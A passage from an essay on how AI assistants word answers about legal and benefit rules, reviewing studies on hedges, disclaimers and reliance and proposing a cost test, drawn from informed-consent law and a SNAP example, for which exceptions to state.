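The evidence on AI legal advice doesn't fit a simple easiness effect. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with a total of 288 people. When participants didn't know who had written the legal advice, they were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's. In an article for Stuff, the researchers say that people who knew the source were as willing to follow ChatGPT as the lawyer.

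The AI advice used more complex language than the lawyers' advice and fewer words, so easy wording is unlikely to be the reason for its appeal. The researchers suggest that the complex language may have been part of the appeal, which would fit the finding by Jonas and colleagues that a scientific style increases trust. The AI's shorter answers and differences in the advice itself could also have contributed.

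Salzmann and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Markowitz in which AI-written science summaries were easier to read and helped people understand the research, but also contributed to the easiness effect. People who ask a chatbot to explain a rule in simple terms may therefore understand it better and also feel more confident.

None of these studies tested the same AI answer about a rule in both easy and difficult wording, with and without an exception that applied to the reader. So it isn't clear how much of a Texan's misplaced confidence would come from the plain wording and how much from leaving out "unless you live in Texas".

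## What hedges and disclaimers do to reliance

A hedge on an AI answer, such as "I'm not sure, but", helps only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones, since otherwise it carries no information. It must also change what readers do, for example by making them check the answer before they act on it. Some researchers have compared the wording of models' answers with whether the answers were correct. Others have shown people answers with hedges or disclaimers and measured how they respond.

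### How often hedges mark wrong answers

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models. Each question had a complete version and one without the detail that identified its subject. A question about which tribe Geronimo led, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters marked the answers for correctness and doubt. They counted phrases such as "I think" and "might" as hedges, but not weaker ones such as "likely" and "generally".

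Of every 100 answers, about 44 were wrong and about 17 had a hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2% of the time, so a hedge was a real but not a strong sign of error. Because 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, a reader who checked only the hedged answers would have caught about 11 of the 44 errors.

Sadi and colleagues also give a single score for how well the wording separated right answers from wrong ones, called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect hedging would score 1 and random hedging 0.5.

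The five models together scored 0.56. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If one wrong answer and one right answer are paired at random, only the wrong one has a hedge in about 22% of pairs, and only the right one does in 8%. In the other 70%, both have a hedge or neither does, so hedges don't help the reader tell which answer is wrong. A disclaimer printed under every answer scores exactly 0.5, because every pair is a tie.

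The incomplete questions are the most like a SNAP question that doesn't name a state. The models asked for the missing detail, or declined to answer, on 33.7% of them and guessed on the rest. Their error rate rose from 39.1% on complete questions to 52.0% on incomplete ones. But they hedged 27.3% of their wrong guesses and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

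Only 27 of the 471 guesses named the subject the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing. For the SNAP question, the model could name its assumption by writing, "Assuming you live in California, your savings won't count." A reader in Texas would then know that the answer didn't apply to her, which "I think" would not tell her.

The exact percentages call for some caution. At first the raters often disagreed about what counted as a hedge, so they reread their definitions and scored the answers for hedging again. They also marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the researchers later corrected 247 labels. The questions came from trivia and knowledge tests, not from people asking about their own benefits. None of the five models was a leading commercial one.

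A test of commercial models found a similar weakness, though. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) collected people's ratings of how confident thousands of sentences sounded, and trained a small model to predict those ratings. The small model then scored how confident answers to SimpleQA, a set of difficult short factual questions, sounded. The AUROC, which measures how well these scores separated correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.50 for GPT-5, no better than chance, and 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.

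When the prompt told the models to hedge if they were unsure, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose to 0.82. The average gap between how confident its answers sounded and how often they were right also fell, from 54 percentage points to 20. GPT-5's score barely improved, to 0.53. Some models can distinguish their weak answers from their strong ones, but their wording shows the difference only when they are prompted to hedge. Part of the gain may come from models declining more questions, because Tao and colleagues counted a refusal as zero confidence.

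### Words for probability

"You probably qualify" can mean that most people in the asker's position qualify, or that the model may have the rule wrong. A careful writer would distinguish the two meanings. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested whether models can do so when given the numbers.

The researchers gave nine models sets of 100 estimates of the chance of an event, such as a flood or a patient having cancer. A set might begin 0.08, 0.06, 0.12. For each set, the model picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on whether its stronger phrases went with higher numbers, and took off points if it never used some of the phrases.

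GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, well ahead of Qwen3-32B at 0.78 and the others, most of them small models. For certainty it scored only 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. Giving the models the summary figures, so they didn't have to work them out from the list, didn't help.

The low certainty scores are not as bad as they look. Even in the most scattered sets, the estimates typically varied by no more than about seven percentage points around their average. A model lost points if it never called such a prediction "completely uncertain", though that was a sensible choice. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues instead scored certainty by the spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. They also acknowledge that some of the models' caution may have been appropriate.

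At least one 2026 model can match "likely" and "very likely" to the right numbers when someone supplies the numbers. Nobody supplies them in an answer about SNAP, so the reader can't tell whether "probably" describes how many states follow a rule or how confident the model is. "Most states ignore savings, and I'm confident of that" makes both clear in a few more words.

### What readers do when they see a hedge

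Readers respond strongly to small differences in wording. In a trivia experiment reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people chose between using a model's answer and looking up the answer themselves. When the model's answer began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 4% relied on it, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Even when it began "I would answer it's", which makes no claim about certainty, 68% relied on it. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), people also take plain statements with no such phrase as confident. Most of the wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues collected were probably plain statements like these.

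The best-known experiment on hedges used harder questions. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them all search the internet. Most participants also saw answers from an invented AI search engine. The researchers adapted these answers from ones Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave in July 2023. The AI was wrong on four of the eight questions.

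One group saw AI answers without hedges. A second saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", on half the answers, and a third saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group had no AI.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
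| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer correctly more often. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of hedge could also be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that hedges matter than that they must be in the first person.

The hedges seem to have worked by making people check. In the first-person group, participants said they had used the AI's answer for 57.4% of questions when it had a hedge and 73.2% when it didn't. They said they had searched the internet themselves for 34.1% of questions when the answer had a hedge and 23.0% when it didn't.

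The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate that an answer was wrong. People did better with hedges because the AI was wrong half the time, which made almost any extra checking worthwhile. Even then, the group with first-person hedges did no better than people who had no AI. If an assistant is right nine times out of ten, random hedges will mostly send people to check correct answers. Some people will give up instead of checking, especially if checking means waiting on hold for a benefits office.

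### What appropriate reliance means

Reliance is appropriate when people follow correct advice and don't follow incorrect advice. Researchers have to count both to measure it.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, did this with 400 people recruited online. Participants answered a question, saw advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and answered again. They had two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT) and two photographs of jars, for which they had to guess the number of beans. The researchers left out cases where the first answer already matched the advice, since nobody can tell whether those people relied on it. For the rest they calculated three figures:

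- the share of good advice that people followed;
- the share of bad advice that people resisted;
- the first share divided by the share of bad advice that people followed.

The third figure is the appropriate reliance ratio. A ratio of 1 means people follow good and bad advice equally often, and a higher ratio means they are better at telling the two apart.

Participants saw the advice in one of four forms: plain, with a disclaimer at the end, with the model's less certain words highlighted in red or pink, or with an argument that implied the answer without stating it. The table shows the results for the LSAT questions.

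| Form of advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice resisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Answer implied | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

With highlighting or an implied answer, people resisted more of the bad advice but also seemed to follow less of the good advice. Only the disclaimer improved the ratio by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.04). It did not do so on the bean task, however the ratio was calculated, and none of the three changes made people's final answers significantly more accurate on either task. Bo and colleagues made 36 such comparisons, so one result at that level is weak evidence for disclaimers.

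The disclaimer included a request to verify the answer because "I may not have complete information about your context". That describes the problem with a SNAP question better than "AI can make mistakes" does. But the LSAT questions included everything participants needed to answer them, so we can't tell from the trial whether the disclaimer would lead a Texan asking about SNAP to wonder whether her state's rules differ.

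People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had used the advice well. On the LSAT questions, it rose more after they followed bad advice or ignored good advice than after they relied on advice appropriately.

The ratio can also mislead, because it can rise while people follow good advice less often. For the beans, on the strictest count, the disclaimer group had a higher ratio than the plain group (1.91 compared with 1.45) but followed good advice less often (39% compared with 47%). Neither difference was statistically significant. Tests of a warning should therefore report both the ratio and how often people followed right answers.

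### Why lower trust is not enough

Suppose 100 people with $10,000 in savings read the SNAP answer, "Your savings won't count against you," with a warning that lowers trust evenly. The answer is true for 80 of them and false for the other 20, and four-fifths of each group believe it. Then 16 people believe it wrongly, and another 16 ignore it although it is right for them.

If a warning lowers belief from 80% to 60% in both groups, the answer misleads 12 people instead of 16, but the number who ignore a correct answer rises from 16 to 32. The ratio is still 1 because readers are no better at telling whether the answer applies to them. Four people may avoid a pointless application, but 16 more may miss out on food assistance.

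Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, found this kind of general fall in trust when they gave people detailed warnings about using AI for health information. In a preregistered experiment, they randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. One group saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", below a series of scripted chats. The other four first read cards about either general or health-specific risks of AI, with or without an explanation of how language models work. Each card included an example of a bad answer. In one, a user wrote that "my partner and I" were planning a family, and the AI assumed that the partner was a husband.

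Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.13 in the group that saw only the usual line and 2.73 in the groups that read the cards. The difference of 0.45 standard deviations is a little under what researchers usually call a medium effect. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones. Explaining how the models work had no clear effect.

People who read the cards rated their confidence in deciding when to use AI for health questions at 3.85 on average, compared with 3.97 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had expected the cards to raise confidence, but only people who already knew more about AI became more confident. In their comments, many participants wrote that they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. One wrote that AI's unreliability "seems to make it useless or require a structured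 way of using it".

Zhou and colleagues measured people's confidence but note that they didn't measure whether people's decisions were right. Less confidence might have been an improvement for some, because among people who saw only the usual "AI can make mistakes" line, those who knew least about AI trusted it most and felt surest about when to use it. The experiment also can't show whether that line does any good, because every group saw a warning.

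### When a disclaimer sounds honest

A disclaimer could also increase trust. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people rated short paragraphs of advice about finance, medicine or AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. One participant took the disclaimer as a sign that the AI knew its own limits, and so trusted the advice more.

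There is little evidence so far that a disclaimer's position changes its effect on readers. In Todkar's study, position made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. The question may not have measured much, because people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even for paragraphs that had no disclaimer, close to the 3.40 for paragraphs with one in bold. Todkar calls the study exploratory, and the 378 ratings came from a small, highly educated group.

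Stronger studies also give little support to general warnings. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people deal with AI errors, including the trial by Bo and colleagues, and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one randomised trial, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not make medical students less willing to take ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In another experiment, discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of it in general but no less influenced by particular false claims. Warning labels on simplified science had a similarly limited effect.

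Blanchard and colleagues suggest separating three things that a warning might change: whether readers suspect an error, whether they check, and whether they rely on the answer. A reader can suspect an error and still act on the answer because checking is too much trouble. Links to sources make checking easier, and in one experiment people who saw them relied less on wrong answers. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

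A disclaimer may not protect the organisation that posts it either. The review cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from the chatbot on its website, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site.

### What each wording lets a reader check

General disclaimers, hedges and conditions leave a reader with different amounts of work.

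| Wording | What it gives her to check | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| "AI can make mistakes." | Everything in the answer | Another source, and time to compare |
| "I'm not sure, but I think your savings won't count." | The rule on savings | A source for that rule |
| "Your savings won't count, unless you live in one of these 11 states: …" | Whether her state is on the list | Nothing she doesn't already know |

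A general disclaimer has the same weakness as the notice in the drug advertisements. The list of states lets the Texan stop relying on the answer while the Ohioan continues to. In the invented example, the list would ideally change the minds of only the 20 of the 100 people for whom the answer is wrong.

None of the studies cited here compares a named exception with a hedge or a disclaimer in the same answer about a rule. The nearest evidence is a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which Blanchard and colleagues describe as more promising than the work on general warnings. People used an AI for tasks in three domains, and those who read descriptions of the kinds of cases in which it tended to fail found more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately. Such a description resembles a condition, since readers can compare it with the case in front of them, but it concerns the AI's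 mistakes, whereas an exception is part of the rule.

A condition can also fail if the reader can't tell whether it is met. Readers know which state they live in, but the swimmer's parents did not know whether a scholarship paid for "services" in the legal sense.

The condition also has to be right, because an outdated list could mislead a reader more than a hedge would. Someone who doesn't find her state on a list of 11 will probably feel surer than someone who read only "usually". A model with uncertain information about one state, such as Alaska, can still give the list and hedge only that entry. Readers in Texas then get a definite answer, and only those in Alaska need to look anything up.

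## Choosing which exceptions to state and when to ask

A doctor proposing an operation has much the same problem as an assistant answering a question about SNAP. The operation could go wrong in dozens of ways, most of them unlikely, and a patient who hears about every one may miss the risk that matters to her or refuse an operation she needs. Courts have worked on this problem for more than fifty years, and many of them require doctors to disclose material risks, meaning roughly those that could affect the patient's decision. An assistant can use a similar test to choose which exceptions to state and, with some rough numbers, to decide whether to answer or ask a question first.

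### What doctors have to disclose

Under the doctrine of informed consent, a doctor must tell a patient what she needs to know before she agrees to treatment. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. set out an influential American test for which risks count as material. A risk is material when a reasonable person in the patient's position "would be likely to attach significance" to it in deciding whether to go ahead. Its significance depends on how often the injury happens and how bad it is, so a doctor may have to mention even a very small chance of death. The court refused to require "full" disclosure, which it considered unrealistic for doctors and generally unnecessary for patients. Doctors also don't have to mention dangers that the patient already knows about or that most people know about, such as infection after surgery.

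The same court applied the test to tooth extraction in *Henderson v. Milobsky* (1978). The defendant had seen three to five cases of numbness, all temporary, in more than 100,000 extractions, or at most one in 20,000. The court agreed that he had no duty to warn of permanent numbness.

Some doctors discuss only risks above 1%. *Legal Disputes over Duties to Disclose Treatment Risks to Patients*, a review of Australian cases, finds no firm basis for that cut-off in the law or in research on patients' attitudes. It describes a sliding scale, on which small risks of catastrophe and large risks of minor harm usually deserve emphasis, but small risks of minor harm don't.

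The UK Supreme Court took the patient's point of view further in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery was pregnant and had diabetes, and her baby had a 9–10% risk of its shoulders getting stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor did not tell her, because women told of this risk tended to ask for a caesarean, which the doctor thought was against their interests. The court held that the doctor should have told her. Under its test, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The judges added that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages", and that "bombarding" a patient with technical information does not fulfil the doctor's duty.

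The doctor kept quiet about the risk because she expected it to change her patients' decisions, which was good evidence that the risk was material. An assistant would be making the same mistake if it left out asset limits so that more people would apply for SNAP.

None of these rulings was about chatbots, and the patient-centred test doesn't bind all American doctors. *Informed Consent in the Restatement of Medical Malpractice* (Hall, 2024), which describes a draft summary of US law that Hall helped to write, reports that the states split almost evenly between this test and one based on what other professionals consider acceptable. Hall also stresses that the law sets the minimum a doctor must meet to avoid liability, not ideal practice.

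Stating an exception is also more useful than stating a medical risk, because an exception covers a definite group and readers can often see at once whether they belong to it. Nobody can tell in advance which patient will have a stroke during surgery, so each patient has to weigh the chance.

### Which risks would change a decision

A patient can find a risk significant and still have the operation. A patient who sues must usually also prove that she, or a reasonable person in her position, would have refused the treatment if the doctor had disclosed the risk. Merz (1991) calls this "decisional causation" in *An Empirical Analysis of the Medical Informed Consent Doctrine*. It gives a more definite question to ask about each piece of information: how many people would decide differently if they had it?

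In 1993, Merz and colleagues applied that question to carotid endarterectomy, an operation on an artery in the neck that lowers the risk of stroke. They used value-of-information analysis, which estimates how much each fact would improve people's ability to choose their best option. They found that learning about the risk of death should lead 15% of patients to decline the operation. The figure was 5% for stroke, 3% for facial paralysis, and lower for seven more risks, from 1.1% for heart attack to 0.01% for broken teeth. The decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff reports these results in a chapter of the FDA guide *Communicating Risks and Benefits*.

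The seven lesser risks add up to 3.5 percentage points, compared with 23 for the top three. Some patients might decline because of more than one risk, so the sums overstate how many decisions would change, but the drop after the third risk is still steep. Fischhoff concludes that the top three would be enough for most patients, though doctors shouldn't hide the rest.

These percentages are not counts of real refusals. The chapter's text describes them as patients who should decline, but its table heading describes them as patients who "would decline". Real patients often don't take in what they hear. Lloyd, Hayes and colleagues (2001) surveyed 71 people waiting for the same operation, and their estimates of the risk of a stroke from surgery ranged from 0% to 65%, when the actual risk was 2%.

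The percentages also don't measure how much each patient gains by changing her mind. The risk of broken teeth would change the minds only of patients for whom the operation has little benefit anyway, so they lose little if they aren't told about it. A full test has to measure how much patients lose as well as how many would decide differently.

### A test for exceptions

Four quantities determine whether an answer should state an exception:

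- *p* is the chance that the exception covers the asker.
- *q* is the chance that reading it prevents the error she would otherwise make.
- *L* is the loss she avoids.
- *c* is the average cost to each reader of including it, in time, confusion and deterrence.

Suppose *N* people read the answer. The exception covers *p* × *N* of them, and stating it saves a share *q* of that group a loss of *L* each. The total saving is *N* × *p* × *q* × *L*. All *N* readers bear the cost, so the total cost is *N* × *c*. Dividing both by *N* gives the test. An exception is material, and the answer should state it, when

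*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

The value of *p* depends on what the asker has revealed. If she says she lives in Texas, *p* is 1 for the Texas asset limit and 0 for Utah's. An assistant should also draw reasonable inferences, as courts expect doctors to do. The permanent resident who asked Emma about an eight-month trip didn't mention citizenship, but many permanent residents hope to apply for it.

*q* is easy to overestimate because the reader has to notice the exception, see that it covers her and act on it. If 80% of the people it covers succeed at each step, *q* is only about 0.5. *q* is close to zero when she already knows about the exception, or when she can't tell whether it applies, as with the swimmer's parents and the word "services".

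Most people forget the burden that each added exception puts on the reader. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products Company* (1988), a construction worker was severely burned when propane escaped from cylinders whose valves he had left open. He argued that the label should have carried four more warnings, including one to close the valves on used cylinders. Judge Williams replied that, after an accident, adding the one warning that would have helped always looks almost effortless, but before the accident the manufacturer would have had to add every other warning of equal value too. He wrote that the main burden is the reader's time and effort, and that each extra item "dilutes the punch of every other item". The court accepted a short label on the cylinder with a fuller pamphlet for the employer.

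Williams cited no experiment for this, and the drug advertisement studies disagreed on whether shorter lists help memory. Still, the fortieth exception in an answer very likely burdens readers more than the first. A writer should therefore add the most valuable exceptions first and stop when the next one would burden readers more than it would help them.

Deterrence belongs in *c* only when people are deterred by mistake. Stating the asset limit has worked if it leads a Texan not to apply, but it adds to *c* if it leads a Californian to give up. People who understand a true condition and decide that the benefit isn't worth the trouble have made their own choice, and the court in *Montgomery* rejected silence as a way to prevent such choices.

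### The SNAP question in dollars

The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates of what happens to real applicants. Suppose 1,000 people with $10,000 in savings ask whether they can get SNAP, without naming their state. Of these, 800 are eligible, and the other 200 live in one of the 11 states where $10,000 is over the limit. An eligible person who gives up loses $1,000, a little over three months of the maximum benefit for someone living alone. An ineligible person who applies loses three hours, worth $60 at $20 an hour.

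| Answer | What it costs the 1,000 askers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably not" | 400 eligible people give up | $400,000 |
| "Most states ignore savings" | 200 ineligible people apply | $12,000 |
| "Most states ignore savings", with the 11 states named | 20 ineligible people apply, and everyone spends $0.50 of time reading the list | $1,700 |
| "Which state do you live in?" | A share *d* leave without replying, and half of the eligible leavers give up | $400,000 × *d* |

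The estimate for "Probably not" assumes that half the eligible people believe it and give up, and that none of the ineligible apply. Propel warned about this kind of harm, in which people drop out before speaking to anyone who could look at their case. "Most states ignore savings" does 33 times less harm because it leads everyone to apply, and a wasted application is far less harmful than a lost benefit.

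Naming the states prevents 90% of the wasted applications in this example. The reading cost of $0.50 is based on a minute and a half at $20 an hour, which is more time than one sentence needs. The inequality gives the same result. With *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.9 and *L* = $60, the list is worth $10.80 to the average asker and costs $0.50. Over 1,000 people, the $10.30 difference adds up to the gap between $12,000 and $1,700.

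Asking for the state first gives the right result for everyone who replies, but someone who leaves without replying still worries that her savings rule her out. If 5% leave, the loss is $20,000, which is more than the loss from the answer that names no states. Even though the example assumes that replying takes no effort, asking is better than giving the list only if *d*, the share who leave, is below 0.425%, or about four people in a thousand. That would be very hard to achieve, because people abandon conversations with chatbots for many reasons.

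### An exception that covers 1% of askers

Another exception might cover ten of the 1,000 askers, perhaps the one for households with a member disqualified for an intentional programme violation. With *q* still at 0.9 and *L* at $60, stating it is worth $0.54 to the average asker. If it also takes $0.50 of reading time, it passes the test by $0.04.

That margin disappears if the sentence leads even a few eligible people to give up. Each of them loses $1,000, so one in every 25,000 askers would cancel the benefit. Even if the sentence took no time to read, one in about 1,850 would be enough. A sentence about violations and federal limits could easily discourage that many people to whom it doesn't apply, so the answer should leave this exception out unless the asker mentions a disqualification.

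A rare exception can still be worth stating if missing it could do serious harm. The MBA student who enrols because she thinks the tuition is deductible could lose thousands of dollars. If the loss is $5,000, an exception covering 1% of askers is worth $45 to the average asker, and one covering 0.1% is still worth $4.50. The eight-month trip is similar, because someone who breaks her continuous residence can't undo the break by reading the rule afterwards.

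### How far the result depends on the numbers

The list of states passes the test under a wide range of assumptions. If only one figure changes, the list is still worth including if it prevents more than about 4% of the wasted applications, if a wasted application costs more than $2.78, or if reading the list costs less than $10.80. The result is more sensitive to how many eligible people the list deters. If more than ten of the 800 give up because of it, the answer without the list is cheaper.

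| Assumption changed | Cost with states named | Asking first is cheapest if *d* is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,700 | 0.4% |
| The list prevents 30% of wasted applications, not 90% | $8,900 | 2.2% |
| The list leads eight eligible people to give up | $9,700 | 2.4% |
| One in ten eligible leavers gives up, not half | $1,700 | 2.1% |
| All three changes together | $16,900 | 15% |

No single change in the table makes "Most states ignore savings" better than naming the states, but all three changes together do, since the shorter answer still costs $12,000. Asking first then also becomes reasonable, if no more than 15% of people leave.

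The example also understates the cost of the shorter answer by assuming that "most states" deters nobody. If 5% of the eligible people gave up because they couldn't tell whether their state was included, the cost would rise by $40,000. The list would reassure many of them. Naming an exception can therefore help people it doesn't apply to as well as those it does, and the inequality accounts for this only if *c* can be negative.

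The result depends mostly on the ratio between the two losses, $1,000 and $60. A reassuring default loses that advantage under a rule where a wrong "yes" costs as much as a wrong "no". An assistant should therefore be much less willing to give a default answer when the SNAP recipient with a new job asks whether she can wait to report it.

### Branching, asking, or answering first

In the SNAP example, each 1% of askers who leave without answering the AI's question adds $4 to the average cost, the same as 12 minutes of reading. A branching answer is therefore better than a question that 1% of askers abandon, as long as people can follow the answer and read it in less than 12 minutes.

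Branching works best when the result depends on one fact that the asker knows and there are only a few possible results. The MBA question has two main branches, employee and self-employed. The SNAP question has 50 states but only two results for someone with $10,000. Branching also lets people keep facts private. Someone who doesn't want to type her immigration status or a past disqualification into a chatbot can still read the branch that covers it.

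The more facts an answer depends on, the better it is to ask about them than to list every branch. Three yes-or-no facts can produce eight branches, and four facts with three possible values each can produce 81. That is too many to expect someone to read to estimate a SNAP payment from household size, income, rent and state. Asking is also better when the user can't apply the legal category but could find out a plain fact, such as what would happen to the swimmer's scholarship after an injury.

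A question is worth asking only if the possible replies would lead to different advice. Someone with $10,000 is over both federal limits, so knowing their age would not change the advice.

An assistant can answer first and then ask: "Probably yes, since most states ignore savings. Which state do you live in?" Someone who leaves without replying still has the default answer. Suppose 10% leave, and everyone else spends $0.50 worth of time replying. Twenty ineligible people apply, at a cost of $1,200, and the replies cost $450, for a total of $1,650. That is about the same as the cost of naming the states. If half of the askers leave, the total is $6,250, compared with $200,000 for asking before answering.

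Whether the assistant gives a default answer before or after its question matters far more than whether it asks at all. It should ask first only when every default would be dangerous or none would be useful.

An assistant that can't ask a clarifying question, or doesn't expect a reply, can state its assumption instead. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested rarely did this.

### Putting the answer in order

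Many readers stop early, so the order of an answer affects *q* for everything in it. The FDA guide describes an analysis of six labels for paint stripper containing methylene chloride, a probable carcinogen. The researchers assumed that users read the first five items on the label and followed any advice in them, and calculated how much vapour the users would inhale. One product's first five items contained much more useful advice than the others' did. The doses came from a model, not from measurements of people, but they illustrate how a complete label can fail because of where its advice appears.

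*Ethics of the fiduciary relationship between patient and physician* recommends that consent documents list the most severe and most likely risks first, instead of ordering risks by organ or by stage of the operation. By the same principle, an answer would list exceptions from the highest value of *p* × *q* × *L* to the lowest, whatever order the statute uses.

The most valuable exception belongs in the same sentence as the result or right next to it, where the homeowners reading their insurance policies would have been less likely to miss it. For the SNAP question, this gives:

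"Probably yes, if your income is low enough. Most states ignore savings, but $10,000 is over the limit in Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana, Kansas, Mississippi, Missouri, South Dakota, Tennessee, Texas, Utah and Wyoming. Students and people who aren't US citizens also have to meet separate rules. If you tell me your state and income, I can check further."

Income comes before the list because it can rule out people in every state. The list then answers the asker's question. The sentence on students and noncitizens is enough to make someone in either group ask, though it doesn't explain their rules.

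### Pointing to exceptions left out

An answer that leaves out exceptions can still tell readers that they exist. "Other exceptions may apply" is only a hedge. Naming the groups the exceptions apply to works better and takes only a few more words.

Suppose five more exceptions each cover a different 1% of askers. Explaining one is worth $0.54 and costs $0.50 in reading time, so each is barely worth including, and explaining all five would make the answer long. A single sentence naming all five groups covers 5% of askers. It prevents a smaller share of their errors, because they have to follow it up, so let *q* fall to 0.5. The sentence is then worth $1.50 for about the same $0.50 of reading time. It might still deter a few people outside the groups, but they can more easily see that the exceptions don't apply to them.

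Courts and legislatures have accepted similar compromises. Under the draft that Hall describes, doctors must mention the material alternatives to a treatment and their basic nature, but they need not give the particular risks and benefits of each. According to Merz, Oregon's law at the time required doctors to describe a procedure in general terms and say that there might be alternatives and risks. They then had to ask whether the patient wanted a fuller explanation, and give it if she did.

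In interviews reported in *Information provision and decision-making in the treatment of abdominal aortic aneurysm*, patients with a swelling in the body's main artery appreciated brief information at first and a more detailed explanation later. Unlike a leaflet, an assistant can supply the detailed explanation within seconds.

A closing pointer has to pass the same test as any other sentence in the answer. If the asker has already given her state, income, age, student status and citizenship, and nothing important remains open, the assistant should answer without adding one. A reader who sees the same closing line on every answer will soon stop reading it.

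### When nobody knows the quantities

One objection is that an assistant doesn't know *p*, *q*, *L* or *c*. Judges have mostly avoided formulas for similar reasons. *The Decision-Analytic Approach to Medical Malpractice Law* notes that courts weigh costs and benefits when deciding whether a doctor acted reasonably, but generally have not adopted an explicitly mathematical test. Merz studied the decided cases and concluded that it is hard to separate what doctors must disclose from what they need not.

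Rough estimates are enough for many exceptions. The benefit of the list of states is about 20 times the burden of reading it, so the list would still be worth including if *p*, *q* and *L* were each half the assumed size. *p* is often the easiest to estimate, from census figures, programme data or the questions people send. A writer who is unsure of *L* can at least tell whether the loss is closer to a wasted afternoon or a lost visa.

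The objection is much stronger for deterrence. In the example, one eligible person who gives up outweighs 16 wasted applications, but researchers have not measured how many people a true but irrelevant exception puts off. Anyone can therefore justify a short answer by assuming a high figure, or a long one by assuming zero. This makes the case for leaving out the 1% exception much weaker than the case for naming the states. The inequality still shows which number the disagreement is about, so that someone can measure it.

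### People in small groups

Another objection is that deciding by averages sacrifices the interests of minorities. An exception that applies to one asker in a thousand will often fail the test, so the answer will mislead that person for the convenience of the other 999.

The inequality gives small groups some protection, since a large *L* can make up for a small *p*. But it counts every dollar equally, and $60 matters more to someone with no income than to someone with a salary. The FDA guide acknowledges that any definition of adequate information involves a judgement about how important different users are, even if the judgement is that they all count equally. In the carotid example, listing only the top three risks would be less adequate if the fourth, heart attack, mattered to patients with special needs or no other source of information. An assistant's developer could likewise give losses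 to some groups double or triple weight, and should do so openly.

Another problem is that the same people can lose out repeatedly. A noncitizen might ask ten questions about benefits, and each time the exception that covers her might fall just below the threshold for being mentioned. Each omission would look reasonable by itself, so a developer would notice the pattern only by adding up the errors for each group across many questions.

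Some harms are grave enough to justify a fixed rule. Louisiana's consent statute, as Merz describes it, requires doctors to disclose known risks of death, brain damage, paralysis, loss of an organ or limb, and disfiguring scars. An equivalent for rule-based questions might cover deportation, prosecution, eviction and the permanent loss of a right. The assistant would state any exception that could lead to one of these, unless the asker's facts rule it out. This would make some answers longer than the inequality would, but it would protect people from a bad estimate of *p*. The rule would also need limits, because giving false information on almost any form can lead to prosecution.

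### A right to the full rule

Some people would reject the whole calculation, arguing that because the rule applies to the asker, she has a right to know all of it, and an assistant should not decide which parts she can handle. In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court similarly based the duty to inform on respect for patients' dignity. Patients often say they want to know everything. In *Patients' Experience on Practice and Applicability of Informed Consent*, a survey of people treated by traditional healers in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, 105 of 129 participants said they would prefer to hear about "all the risks", while 21 wanted to hear about none.

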